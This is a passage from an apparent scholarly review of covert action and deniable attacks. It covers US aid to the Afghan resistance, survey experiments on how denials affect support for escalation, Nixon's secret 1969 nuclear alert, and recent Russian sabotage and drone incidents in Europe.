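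According to a record available from the Wilson Center, the CIA told a White House meeting soon afterward that about 40,000 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and that Egypt was sending equipment for the rebels through Pakistan. Participants thought the strength of the resistance would depend partly on how much covert support came by that route. Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, therefore had great influence over the program. He was furious when news of it leaked. According to an American document published by the Office of the Historian, he threatened to stop all participation if there were more leaks.

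Zia must have assumed that Soviet intelligence would learn about convoys of weapons crossing his border. His anger suggests that he feared publicity more than detection, as Carson's theory predicts. Washington worried about publicity too. Preble (2019) writes in *Covert Wars, To What End?* that American officials hid the aid because they thought revealing Pakistan's role might bring a Soviet attack on the country.

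To put pressure on Pakistan, Soviet and Afghan aircraft repeatedly crossed the border and bombed its territory, and the Afghan secret police planted bombs in its cities. Zia let the weapons through anyway, but he tried to keep the fighting below the level at which Moscow might launch a major attack on Pakistan. Letting the weapons through despite the bombing gave Moscow good evidence of Zia's resolve, but less direct evidence of American resolve, because Pakistanis were the ones being bombed.

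The danger to Pakistan mattered to Washington only so far as the United States felt obliged to protect it. American leaders openly increased that obligation. In 1981, the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years, and it also sold Pakistan F-16 fighters. Abandoning Pakistan after that would have been embarrassing, so the open alliance helped tie American hands, while the covert program sank costs. Moscow saw both at once, so it is impossible to tell from the Afghan case how convincing the covert aid would have been without the alliance.

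#### A program that stopped being secret

The program's cost rose from $20–30 million in 1980 to $630 million in 1987. The National Security Archive describes it as the CIA's largest covert operation. At first, the CIA mostly bought Soviet-designed weapons from countries such as Egypt and China, so that a captured rifle would not prove American involvement. The program still became an open secret. In September 1981, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, said on American television that the United States had been buying Egyptian weapons for the rebels.

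In March 1985, Reagan signed a directive that authorized more sophisticated weapons. Preble explains that the aim also changed, from harassing the Soviet army to forcing it out, though the administration still concealed some activities to prevent escalation. The best-known weapon was the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile used against helicopters and low-flying planes. Rebels first used it in combat in September 1986.

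The Stinger was American-made, so sending it gave up what was left of the disguise. Officials had long argued about sending it, partly because they feared Soviet retaliation against Pakistan. When they finally agreed, they showed Moscow that they worried less about that risk or were more willing to accept it. The rebels also badly needed the weapon. As with Kissinger's shipments to Angola, the action both helped on the battlefield and conveyed resolve, and it is hard to say how much each effect mattered.

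There is some evidence of what Soviet leaders concluded. On 13 November 1986, less than two months after the first Stinger attack, the Politburo discussed how to end the war. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, told his colleagues that the Americans did not want a settlement and benefited from a long war, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. They clearly did not expect Washington to lose interest, but they could have concluded this from American speeches and diplomacy as well as from the weapons. Gorbachev had also wanted to leave Afghanistan even before any Stingers arrived. The last Soviet troops withdrew in February 1989. Carson and Yarhi-Milo conclude that rivals drew inferences about resolve from covert aid, which is plausible here, but those inferences did not necessarily end the war.

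#### What the aid predicted

O'Rourke finds the case studies circular at times. A state that intervenes covertly seems to convey only that it is willing to intervene covertly, which the rival has already seen. She asks whether covert action can convey a willingness to do anything else.

A useful signal helps the rival predict something it has not yet seen. The whole American program in Angola cost about as much as the first year of lethal aid to Afghanistan. Congress ended the Angolan program within months, while annual spending on the Afghan one grew more than twentyfold. A Soviet analyst who judged American resolve by these sums alone would have drawn the same conclusion in both cases and been badly wrong in one of them.

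The analyst could have done better by looking at the politics around the spending. In 1975, many legislators wanted to avoid another Vietnam. In the 1980s, Congress often pressed the CIA to do more, Saudi Arabia shared the cost, and the United States had openly committed itself to Pakistan. These facts were largely public. Covert spending probably helped confirm what these facts suggested, but it seems to have been a poor guide on its own.

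Neither case offers much evidence that covert aid signals a willingness to fight openly. The United States did not send combat troops to Angola or Afghanistan, and Moscow had little reason to expect them. In Afghanistan, covert aid was mainly a sign that more covert aid would follow. That was useful for Soviet leaders to know, even if O'Rourke may consider it a modest message, because they had to decide whether to keep fighting rebels who would be well armed for years.

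### Concealment that reassures

A rival also wants to know whether the sponsor is planning something worse than it has seen. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, explain why a government's ordinary peaceful behavior can be reassuring even if the government sacrifices nothing to show its intentions. They argue that a government that hides its preparations for an attack carries out the policy less well, because officials have to watch one another and share less information. Most scholars had assumed that a hostile government could behave peacefully in public while it prepared to attack, without any such drawback.

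Their model has two governments, a sender and a receiver:

1. The sender decides whether to accept the existing situation or pursue a hostile policy. It knows how costly hostility would be for itself, but the receiver does not.
2. A hostile sender chooses a level of secrecy, *s*, between 0 and 1. Secrecy reduces the value of the policy from 1 to 1 − α*s*, where α measures how much damage secrecy does.
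3. The receiver fails to detect the hostile policy with probability *s*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the sender's transparency, meaning how hard it is for the sender to conceal its internal communications.
4. The receiver either accommodates the sender or contains it. Containment defeats a hostile policy, but it costs the receiver something even if the sender was peaceful.

In the most relevant case, the receiver contains a sender it catches and accommodates one that appears peaceful, so a hostile sender gains only if it escapes detection. Its expected gain, before its own costs, is *s*(1 − *t*)(1 − α*s*). Yoder and Spaniel show in their appendix that the best level of secrecy is *s* = 1/(2α), which makes this gain (1 − *t*)/(4α). The gain shrinks as transparency rises, so fewer senders choose to be hostile.

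As an example, again with invented numbers, let α be 1. A hostile sender then chooses *s* = 0.5, which halves the value of its policy. Suppose accepting the existing situation lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1, and being hostile lowers it by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The sender will be hostile if that amount is below 0.1 + (1 − *t*)/4. Containment lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.3.

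| | Transparency 0 | Transparency 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sender is hostile | 35% | 20% |
| Chance that a hostile policy escapes detection | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that a sender who appears peaceful is really hostile | 21% | 5% |

When transparency is 0.6, the receiver can be fairly confident in a government that appears peaceful, because hostility is less tempting for the sender and the receiver is more likely to notice it. Peaceful governments benefit without making any special gesture.

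Some transparency can help a hostile sender. If containment is easy enough, a receiver that can see very little will contain every sender, including peaceful ones. Somewhat more transparency can lead the receiver to accommodate some senders that appear peaceful, which also benefits a hostile sender that escapes detection. If transparency keeps rising, detection becomes so likely that the hostile sender loses this benefit.

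The model is about reassurance, so it cannot explain how covert aid shows resolve. Its hostile policy also works only if the receiver fails to notice it, whereas Soviet leaders knew about the American weapons in Afghanistan. But the model does help explain how a rival can judge whether a larger plan lies behind a visible covert program. If the sponsor could hardly have hidden a larger plan, the lack of evidence for one is reassuring. The American government leaked so much about its aid to the Afghan rebels that Moscow could be fairly sure Washington was not secretly preparing to send an army through Pakistan.

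Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the model with Germany's reassurances in July 1914, a crisis that ended in a world war. China's entry into the Korean War is another warning. American commanders had seen only a small part of the Chinese force, but this should not have reassured them, because China could conceal so much.

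## What experiments show about denied attacks

Large covert programs such as the American one in Afghanistan were seldom hard to notice. Cormac and Aldrich argue that plausible deniability was largely a myth even in the early Cold War. A book about the CIA's secret work in Europe came out in 1953, six years after Congress created the agency. Archives in the former Soviet bloc show that Soviet intelligence knew about many supposedly secret Western operations. Some of the "secret armies" of the period had as many as 40,000 members, and Cormac and Aldrich call the secrecy around them "pantomime".

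A denial may affect how others respond even when hardly anyone believes it. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich think that the lack of acknowledgment helped defuse the crisis. Sometimes a state needs others to disbelieve it. When Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, it also wanted to deter Iran, which required Iranian leaders to see through its refusal to admit the raid.

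A denial can also be too convincing. In 1980, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that the intelligence service MI6 was arming the Afghan resistance. He thought a denial would give Moscow less reason to look for a political solution, and that critics at home would say Britain did not back its words with action. Britain ended up hinting at more covert action than it was carrying out.

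Historical cases cannot show how much difference a denial makes, because governments choose when to issue one and probably do so when they expect it to work. Researchers avoid this problem in survey experiments by giving randomly chosen groups stories that differ only in whether the attacker admits the attack, then comparing the groups' reactions.

### Tankers in the Persian Gulf

Bloch and McManus ran three such experiments on Americans. Participants read a short fictional news report in which warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. Everyone read some evidence about who was responsible. One group then read that the accused country's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the other read that the minister had denied involvement.

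Participants rated four possible American responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war followed by an invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more support for escalation.

Two of the experiments used thin evidence. Independent observers said the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels in one experiment and Qatari ones in the other. In another experiment, Iran was again accused, but the evidence also included witnesses on several ships, American satellite images, intelligence from other governments and investigative journalists' findings. Bloch and McManus acknowledge that the public rarely gets this much evidence in reality.

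| | Iran, thin evidence | Qatar, thin evidence | Iran, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2022 | September 2022 | July 2023 |
| Participants | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Fall in support for escalation after a denial | about 14 points | about 20 points | under 3 points |
| Estimated fall due to uncertainty | 4.4 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Estimated fall due to reputation | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Estimated fall due to insult | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.8, which could be chance |

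When the evidence against Iran was thin, a denial lowered the average rating for an airstrike by 22 percent and for war by 19 percent. These are large effects for one sentence from a government that most Americans distrust. The effect was larger for Qatar, probably because participants found a denial from a friendlier country easier to believe.

The effect almost disappeared when the evidence was strong. It did not meet the standard Bloch and McManus had set in advance, though it did in an alternative analysis that accounted for participants' demographics. Participants were slightly less supportive of condemning or sanctioning Iran after a denial, but their support for airstrikes and war did not clearly change.

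Bloch and McManus conclude that even a thin veneer of covertness reduces the risk of escalation. Their evidence supports this best when people have room for doubt. A ship that looks Iranian may not be Iranian, so a sensible reader of the thin-evidence story could have believed the denial. The strong-evidence story is much closer to an open secret, and the denial did little there. Bloch and McManus ran that experiment ten months later with different people, so the comparison is imperfect, but the stronger evidence is the obvious explanation for the difference.

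The experiments also compare a denial only with a confession. If support for escalation is 14 points higher after a confession than after a denial, the confession may have angered people, the denial may have calmed them, or both. A group that read nothing about the attacker's response would have helped separate these effects. It would also have been useful because governments usually say nothing about truly covert operations, and many neither confirm nor deny open secrets when asked. Bloch and McManus expect silence and ambiguous statements to reduce support for escalation less than a flat denial does, but did not test this.

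### Doubt, reputation and insult

Bloch and McManus considered three reasons why a denial might make people less eager to escalate:

- People may become less certain who was responsible, and worry about attacking the wrong country.
- They may think that doing nothing will damage their country's reputation less, because a denied attack is not an open challenge.
- They may feel less insulted, because the attacker has avoided showing contempt for their country in public.

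The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much each reason contributed to the fall in support for escalation. For uncertainty, they estimated how much the denial lowered people's certainty about who attacked, and how closely support for escalation followed certainty among people who had read the same statement. Combining the two estimates gives the part of the fall due to uncertainty.

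Uncertainty accounted for 32 percent of the effect in the thin-evidence experiment on Iran and 60 percent in the one on Qatar. Reputation accounted for 22 and 23 percent, respectively, and insult for 10 percent in both.

The strong-evidence experiment is harder to interpret. Greater uncertainty about Iran's guilt would, by itself, have lowered support for escalation by an estimated 5.3 points, roughly twice the denial's total effect. Apart from creating this uncertainty, the denial seems to have raised support by nearly 3 points, perhaps because people disliked being lied to. But the increase could easily be due to chance, and participants did not report feeling more insulted after the denial.

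Surprisingly, a denial created some doubt even in people who had just read about satellite images and intelligence from several governments. Bloch and McManus suggest that many Americans distrust their government and the press, partly because of the false reports about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. They also mention motivated reasoning, the habit of rejecting evidence for things one would prefer not to be true. For instance, someone who dislikes war has a reason to believe a denial.

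In the experiments, trust in the news and in government made no consistent difference to how well denials worked. If distrust were the main cause, denials should have worked best on the most distrustful participants. Bloch and McManus take the finding as a sign that their results may hold in other countries with different levels of trust. But it weakens their warning that growing distrust will make the United States more vulnerable to denied attacks.

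The estimates for the three reasons are less reliable than the overall effects. Bloch and McManus could randomly assign the denial but not doubt or a feeling of insult, which they asked about only after participants had rated the responses. Someone who had just opposed an airstrike might have expressed more doubt about Iran's guilt to seem consistent, which would make uncertainty look more important than it was.

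### An explosion in Poland

*Does plausible deniability work?* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) found no such benefit from denial. In May 2022, the researchers asked 854 US residents to imagine a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. In the scenario, President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but could not rule out an accident. Respondents then read that Russia had either claimed or denied responsibility.

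The denial did not significantly change support for an American airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine, or for going to war with Russian forces there. It did make participants less willing to stop the weapons, as Putin wanted. In this experiment, denying the attack weakened the attacker's power to coerce without protecting it from retaliation.

In *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon discuss several reasons why an unclaimed attack might coerce poorly. The target may not know what the attacker wants, though Putin's demand was fairly clear in this story. The target may also take the denial as a sign of weak resolve, as O'Rourke suspects of covert action in general, or doubt that a government that lies about an attack would keep a promise to stop. A simpler possibility is that some participants thought the explosion was an accident and so saw no attack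 to give in to.

Several differences could explain why the two teams reached different results about escalation, but the possibility of an accident is not one of them. A Russian confession would have confirmed that there had been an attack, so a confession and a denial should have left participants with very different beliefs. If uncertainty restrains people, the denial should have had a large effect.

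Russia's strength is a better explanation. Bloch and McManus chose attackers much weaker than the United States, and they expect denials to matter less when the attacker is powerful, because many people will oppose escalation anyway. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many participants presumably thought war with a nuclear power was a terrible idea whether or not Russia admitted responsibility.

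Putin's warning may also have mattered. It made Russia the obvious suspect, and because it was public, a later denial could hardly persuade people that Russia had not challenged NATO.

The teams also measured escalation differently. Pischedda and Cheon report on the use of force, while Bloch and McManus's scale includes condemnation and sanctions. That may explain part of the difference in results, since only these milder responses clearly changed in the strong-evidence experiment. It cannot explain all of it, because the largest percentage falls in the thin-evidence experiment on Iran were for airstrikes and war.

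The two teams disagree less than they appear to. When participants had good reason to think they knew who was responsible, neither team found that a denial clearly reduced support for military force. With a sample of 854, Pischedda and Cheon could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, but probably not one of 14. A cleaner test would put Russia in the tanker story and change nothing else.

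### How sure the target says it is

The target government also influences what its public believes about an attack. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied whether an attack was physical or cyber, how much damage it did, when the target discovered it and how certain the attribution was. Participants supported retaliation at high rates regardless of the damage. Support was lower when the attack was discovered late or the attribution was uncertain, for both physical attacks and cyberattacks.

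Bloch and McManus point out that participants in that experiment had only a terse official statement as evidence, and the accused country did not respond. People with other evidence might pay less attention to how certain their government claims to be. Still, the result suggests that a government that does not want to retaliate can reduce the pressure to do so by saying it isn't sure.

A government can also choose not to accuse anyone. Edwards (2017) notes that Syria did not immediately acknowledge the Israeli raid on its reactor, let alone blame Israel. To make Japan release a detained fishing-boat captain, China once stopped exporting rare earths that Japanese electronics companies needed. Japan did not directly accuse China. In both cases, retaliation would have been difficult and might have led to escalation. A government's public doubts are therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

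Professing doubt about who carried out an attack is less likely to calm the public when the suspect is a rival. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose whether to retaliate for cyberattacks and against whom. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which intelligence sources might be 70 percent certain that China had carried out one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain had carried out another. Participants supported retaliation less when certainty was lower, but doubt reduced their support more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. This fits the larger effect that Bloch and McManus found for Qatar. The countries most likely to attack each other covertly may therefore gain the least from doubt.

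#### Milder retaliation, but more of it

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) separates deniability from uncertainty about who attacked. An attacker can make an attack deniable by using a proxy, such as a militia it supports, or a cyberattack, even if everyone knows who is behind it. In the paper's experiment, cadets at the US Military Academy were more likely to want to escalate after deniable attacks than after undeniable ones, but they preferred less intense responses.

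Deniable attacks may create a problem for deterrence. Striking a proxy does little harm to its sponsor, so a target that wants to prevent further attacks may feel it has to escalate. But a very harsh response may look disproportionate to audiences at home and abroad. In experiments by Scott Williamson, people wanted to retaliate against proxies just as forcefully as against the states that sponsored them, even though they blamed the sponsor less when it acted through a proxy.

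This doesn't contradict Bloch and McManus, who kept the attack the same and varied what the accused government said about it. Sukin and Hedgecock varied who carried out the attack and how. A state could use a deniable method and say nothing, or send its regular navy and lie about it, and the public might react differently to each.

Whether milder but more frequent retaliation is safer depends on how wars escalate. If the main danger is one devastating reprisal, deniability should help. But Carson worries about a chain of reprisals that leaders cannot stop, and frequent small reprisals could start one.

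### Why the target is sure and others doubt

An attacker that wants to coerce in secret needs the target to be confident enough about who attacked to understand the threat. It also needs third parties to be doubtful enough that they don't punish the attacker or help the target retaliate.

The simplest explanation is that the target has better intelligence, as the United States did in Korea through radio intercepts. The target may also keep what it knows private to avoid escalation. But that silence cannot explain cases in which the target publicly accuses the attacker and others remain unconvinced.

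Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's disclosure dilemma helps explain those cases. As with the Korean intercepts, a government may be able to convince others only by publishing intelligence that would expose its source. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that cyberattacks make the dilemma worse because publishing the evidence can draw attention to an unrepaired weakness or reveal how the target detects intruders.

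Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, doubt that this explains every disagreement. In 2007, Estonia accused Russia of a wave of cyberattacks, but officials from other NATO countries did not, even though the allies share a lot of intelligence. In 2019, the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman and tried hard to persuade Japan and Germany, both close allies, but they considered the evidence insufficient.

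These examples are suggestive at best. Allies do not share everything, and a government may say it is unconvinced because it wants to avoid a confrontation. Pischedda and colleagues recognize that such statements can be insincere. They note that only Syria and Belarus, both allies of Russia, blamed Ukraine for destroying the Kakhovka dam. But they also note that Ukraine's four largest donors refrained from blaming Russia, which suggests that governments do not base their accusations on convenience alone.

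#### Anger and certainty

Pischedda and colleagues propose that targets are more certain partly because they are angrier. Earlier psychological research found that anger makes people feel certain and look for someone to blame. Angry people also examine evidence less carefully and dismiss facts that do not fit their existing beliefs. Third parties are less angry, so the same evidence may leave them unsure.

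In one experiment, researchers showed 402 American adults a report of a terrorist attack that had caused hundreds of casualties, with a photograph of a ruined building. They randomly varied whether the attack had hit "your country" or "a foreign country", and whether anyone had claimed responsibility, so about 100 people saw each of the four versions. In every version, intelligence and media reports pointed to the Sons of Freedom, a group that wanted foreign troops to leave its homeland. Because the group was invented, participants had no earlier opinion of it.

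When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 percent of respondents whose own country was the target were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom had done it, compared with 34 percent when the target was a foreign country. When the group had claimed the attack, there was no significant difference, as one would expect if anger matters mainly when the evidence is ambiguous.

At the end of the survey, participants chose the word that best described how they felt. Thirty-three percent of those whose own country was the target chose anger, compared with 20 percent of the others. Pischedda and colleagues estimate that anger explains a quarter of the effect of being the target. People from the target country also reported more fear, but fear did not help explain their confidence.

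The experiment shows clearly that people can judge the same evidence differently when their own country is the target. Anger appears to explain only about a quarter of the 17-point difference, or about 4 points, and the researchers accept that other mechanisms may contribute. Participants also reported their feelings after naming a culprit, so some may have become angry because they had decided whom to blame. However, an invented attack can produce only mild anger, and a real one might have a much larger effect.

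Anger would help an attacker make sure its target knows who was responsible, but it would do little to help the target understand anything subtler. Pischedda and colleagues warn that angry people may ignore conciliatory gestures and read hostile intent into accidents. A target could therefore identify the sender of a covert signal but miss the restraint it was meant to convey.

Anger could also lead people to blame the wrong country. Pischedda and colleagues cannot tell whether anger makes people more or less accurate in assigning blame, because their story never reveals who carried out the attack.

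### From citizens to governments

None of these experiments tests whether a rival government understands a denial as a sign of restraint. Bloch and McManus deliberately left this out because they expected it to matter mostly to elites. Their results concern public pressure on leaders, and only when the public knows about the attack, so they offer little evidence about a secret as well kept as the air war over Korea.

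Leaders often have better intelligence than voters, so a denial should create less doubt in their minds. They may still care about reputation, perhaps more than voters do. Removing the estimated effect of uncertainty from Bloch and McManus's results gives a rough idea of how a denial would affect people who are sure who attacked. With thin evidence, a denial still lowers support for escalation by about 10 points for Iran and 8 for Qatar. With strong evidence, it raises support by about 3 points, though the increase may be due to chance. A leader who has seen the satellite images is probably most like the participants who read about them, and their answers give little reason to expect a denial to make that leader less willing to escalate.

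Pischedda and colleagues cite research in which foreign policy elites responded to experiments much as the public did. Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets are also closer to decision-makers than an ordinary sample, but they are students at the start of their careers. They do not have to answer to voters or allies, and their survey choices put no lives at risk.

Public opinion constrains governments, particularly democratic ones, but governments also shape it. Participants answered soon after reading a short story, without hearing a president's speech or an opposition leader's calls for revenge, or seeing funerals on television. Bloch and McManus also fixed the evidence to isolate the effect of the denial, whereas a real government can decide how much evidence to release. A government that wants to avoid escalation could make an attacker's weak denial more believable by keeping its best evidence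 secret.

Surveys may also miss concessions that governments make quietly. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, argues that deniable attacks, such as sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic, give the target a chance to comply inconspicuously. But Pischedda and Cheon's participants judged whether to meet a public demand from Putin. A government might refuse such a demand and then quietly slow its arms deliveries, and it would have good reason to explain the delay some other way.

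## How covert signals fail

For a deniable attack to make a rival give way, the rival has to notice it, work out who was behind it and realize that it was deliberate. The rival also has to see it as a sign of determination rather than weakness, and decide that giving way is better than resisting. If the sender wants to avoid a public quarrel, the rival must keep quiet as well. Covert signals can fail at any of these points, though some failures are much better documented than others.

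### A secret nuclear alert

In October 1969, seven months after the first B-52 raid on Cambodia, Nixon tried another secret signal. From 13 to 30 October, American forces around the world staged a nuclear alert. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon wanted to show his anger at Soviet support for North Vietnam and shock Soviet leaders into pressing Hanoi for concessions. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that General Wheeler wanted his commanders to take steps that Soviet observers would notice but that were "not threatening in themselves". He suggested periods of radio silence, a closer watch on Soviet ships and, in some areas, keeping combat planes on the ground.

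The Soviets did not respond as Nixon had hoped, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Newly released papers show Soviets didn’t bite on Nixon’s ‘madman strategy’*. It is unclear whether they missed the alert, misunderstood it or ignored it. Grounded planes and silent radios have many possible explanations, and neither indicates a connection to Vietnam.

Commanders also did not carry out Nixon's orders quite as he wanted. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003), they resisted or ignored some orders and followed others more vigorously than he had intended, when it suited their own organizations, so anything Soviet analysts saw was partly a product of military routine.

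Even the purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians found "no definitive explanation" in the records. They treat pressure over Vietnam as one of two main explanations offered afterward. Soviet analysts, who lacked the historians' access to American files, could hardly have been sure what the alert was for.

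Cases in which a government blamed the wrong state for a covert signal are harder to find, perhaps because governments seldom admit such mistakes. Slow identification is better documented. After arsonists attacked the Marywilska 44 shopping center in Warsaw in 2024, Polish authorities took more than a year to trace the attack to Russia through a network of proxies, according to *War Without End* (2026), a study by the Center for European Policy Analysis. If Moscow meant the fire as a reply to something Poland had just done, the Poles could not have been sure of it in time for the message to matter.

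### Accident or attack?

The Baltic Sea is shallow enough for a ship to damage a cable by dragging its anchor. CBS News points out that this makes accidents more likely and sabotage easier to deny. U.S. and European intelligence officials have suggested that recent cable damage was accidental. The Kyiv Independent opinion article *Russia’s Baltic Sea sabotage is no accident, it’s strategy* rejects that view, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Targets NATO Frontline States* describes damage to a cable in December 2025 as attempted sabotage.

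If the ships' crews were careless, there was no signal to miss. If Russia ordered the damage, the officials either failed to recognize a signal or chose not to say they had received one, and their public statements cannot show which.

The case against Russia is stronger for some recent incidents than for others:

| Date | Incident | Who blames whom |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Damage to a Finnish-Estonian power line and four telecoms cables | Finland seized the tanker *Eagle S* on suspicion of causing it |
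| September 2025 | More than 20 drones in Polish airspace | CEPA identifies the drones as Russian |
| September 2025 | Drone sightings stop flights at Copenhagen's airport for over four hours | CEPA calls them suspected Russian drones |
| November 2025 | Explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway | CEPA counts it among Russian sabotage carried out by proxies |
| December 2025 | Damage to a Baltic telecoms cable | Finnish and Estonian authorities seized the cargo ship *Fitburg*, which had allegedly dragged its anchor |

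Evidence may still emerge long after an incident. In July 2026, the International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded that ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers with unclear registration and insurance, had likely launched some of the drones that entered NATO airspace in 2025. Small Wars Journal reports that the institute used public information and interviews with European defense and intelligence officials. The finding does not establish where any particular drone came from.

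The possibility that a target will read a covert attack as a sign of weakness is mostly theoretical, and O'Rourke raised it about covert action in general. There is more evidence that an attacker may read a restrained reply as weakness. On 12 September 2025, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more fighter jets and anti-drone equipment to its eastern members. Another Russian drone appeared over Romania within a day, and three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace within a week. CEPA infers from Russian behavior that Moscow sees NATO's fear of escalation as a vulnerability to exploit, but the flights may have been planned before the announcement.

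### Ukraine exposes the Russian army

Russian soldiers without insignia appeared in Crimea in late February 2014. Troitskiy's policy memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, describes how Moscow's account of them changed. In March, President Putin said the men belonged to local "self-defense forces" and had bought their uniforms in shops, but he later acknowledged that they were Russian troops. In May 2015, Ukrainian forces in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine captured two men who said they were Russian army officers, and the Russian government disowned them.

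Ukraine had little reason to help Russia keep its secret. In Carson's theory, rivals stay silent to keep a war small, but this war was on Ukrainian territory, and Kyiv needed foreign governments to recognize the Russian role before they would punish Moscow or send help. Silence would also have achieved little, because others were exposing the operation. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) describes how social media posts in 2014 conclusively proved a Russian deployment.

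Russia's denials also failed to reassure Western governments that its aims were limited. Troitskiy, then teaching at a Moscow university, argued that repeated false assurances had destroyed their trust in official Russian statements. After a new rebel offensive in early 2015, many Western negotiators began to doubt that Moscow wanted only to influence eastern Ukraine and Kyiv's foreign policy. Some thought it might be trying to break up Ukraine or discredit NATO. A compromise over Ukraine alone then looked less useful to them.

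Leaders who hide an intervention to signal restraint face a serious credibility problem. The disguise may show that they want to avoid an open war, but if they lie about having soldiers in a country, it is hard to believe them about where those soldiers will stop. Russia openly invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the doubts in 2015 about its restraint were at least reasonable.

Troitskiy thought an open campaign would almost certainly have been worse for Russia, bringing harsher sanctions and a risk of fighting NATO, so he did not conclude that the covert approach was irrational. He also suggested that Moscow had learned from its 2008 war with Georgia, when open fighting provoked strong Western objections. Covert action can be better for the sender than open action even when it reassures no one.

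### A warning without a demand

In his 2026 article, Troitskiy uses the term "tacit coercion" for deniable attacks that warn an adversary to adjust its behavior discreetly. Ordinary deterrence depends on clear red lines and explicit threats. Tacit coercion leaves both unspoken, so the target has to work out what it is supposed to do and how much worse the next attack might be.

If Western governments publicize every attack, they will find it harder to compromise quietly and may come under pressure to retaliate. But playing down the attacks in public while privately recognizing the pattern, Troitskiy warns, may make such attacks seem normal and encourage worse ones.

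In *Europe's Strategic Trap*, Iven, Mansfield and colleagues (2026) argue that Russia has already coerced one government this way. In September 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed lending Ukraine money drawn from frozen Russian central bank assets. Euroclear, a financial institution in Brussels, held about €193 billion of those assets, so the plan depended on Belgium. On 1 October, a Kremlin spokesman warned that the plan would rebound on the "main depositories". The following night, Belgians began reporting drones over military sites. The sightings peaked between 29 October and 9 November and briefly closed two airports. In December, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, blocked the loan.

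Iven and colleagues admit the case has gaps. Belgium never officially blamed anyone, Russia denied involvement, and nobody recovered a drone. Many sightings were false alarms, although Belgian military intelligence found no plausible explanation other than drones for 42 of roughly 250 reported sightings over military sites. On 7 November, Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, said the drones were a warning to Belgium not to touch the assets. So at least one government seems to have understood the message, whether or not Russia sent it.

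Belgium also had good financial reasons to refuse. Russia could have sued it under an investment treaty, and France and Italy opposed the loan on similar grounds even though no drones had flown over them. The timing fits the argument less well than Iven and colleagues suggest. In their account, Russia stops attacking once the target complies, but the drones had mostly gone by 9 November, almost six weeks before De Wever blocked the loan. They also say the Russian Foreign Ministry issued a second warning hours before the first sighting, but the briefing they cite is dated 8 October.

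If Russia did send the drones, it gained something but did not end European aid. EU leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, about two-thirds of its projected needs. Belgium also announced a €500 million anti-drone program. Pakistan in the 1980s is a clearer case of a government that understood the pressure and did not yield. It let weapons through to the Afghan resistance while Soviet and Afghan aircraft bombed its territory.

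#### Who is sending the message?

Iven and colleagues see the attacks as a deliberate strategy. They find no recorded attacks on countries that do not support Ukraine, such as Hungary, Serbia and Switzerland. They also mention explosions at warehouses of the Bulgarian arms manufacturer EMCO days after Bulgaria announced that it would join a coalition supplying artillery shells to Ukraine.

CEPA argues that the Russian security services reward initiative and count almost any disruption as a success, even if the operation fails or becomes public. Exposure can help them at home by supporting the government's claim to be standing up to a hostile West. If CEPA is right, some Russian officials welcome the publicity that Carson expected to worry both sides.

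The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since Moscow could choose the countries and let the services choose the targets. But the more freedom the services have, the less any single fire or severed cable reveals about what the Kremlin wants. A European government might then make a concession and still be attacked, because nobody in Moscow had linked the attacks to that decision.

CEPA's own evidence is a collection of incidents since 2021, which it classes as "confirmed" or "highly likely". An incident is confirmed if government or journalistic sources have verified that Russian authorities planned or initiated it, and highly likely if such sources report a high likelihood that they did. The maps and charts combine the two categories, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of Russian responsibility for any one incident.

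CEPA blames the failure to deter these attacks on how European governments handle them. Police treat sabotage as ordinary crime, and maritime authorities treat damaged cables as accidents. Responses come late, partly because allies need to agree and partly because governments wait for proof that would satisfy a court. Governments also leave it unclear what they would do, for fear of escalation. CEPA recommends four changes:

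1. Allies should consult one another routinely about patterns of attacks, without waiting for a single grave incident.
2. Military and intelligence bodies should coordinate the response, while police continue to investigate individual suspects.
3. Governments should agree in advance on a set of responses, such as cyber operations, stopping ships that support covert activity, and economic measures that limit Russia's ability to fight.
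4. They should use these responses consistently.

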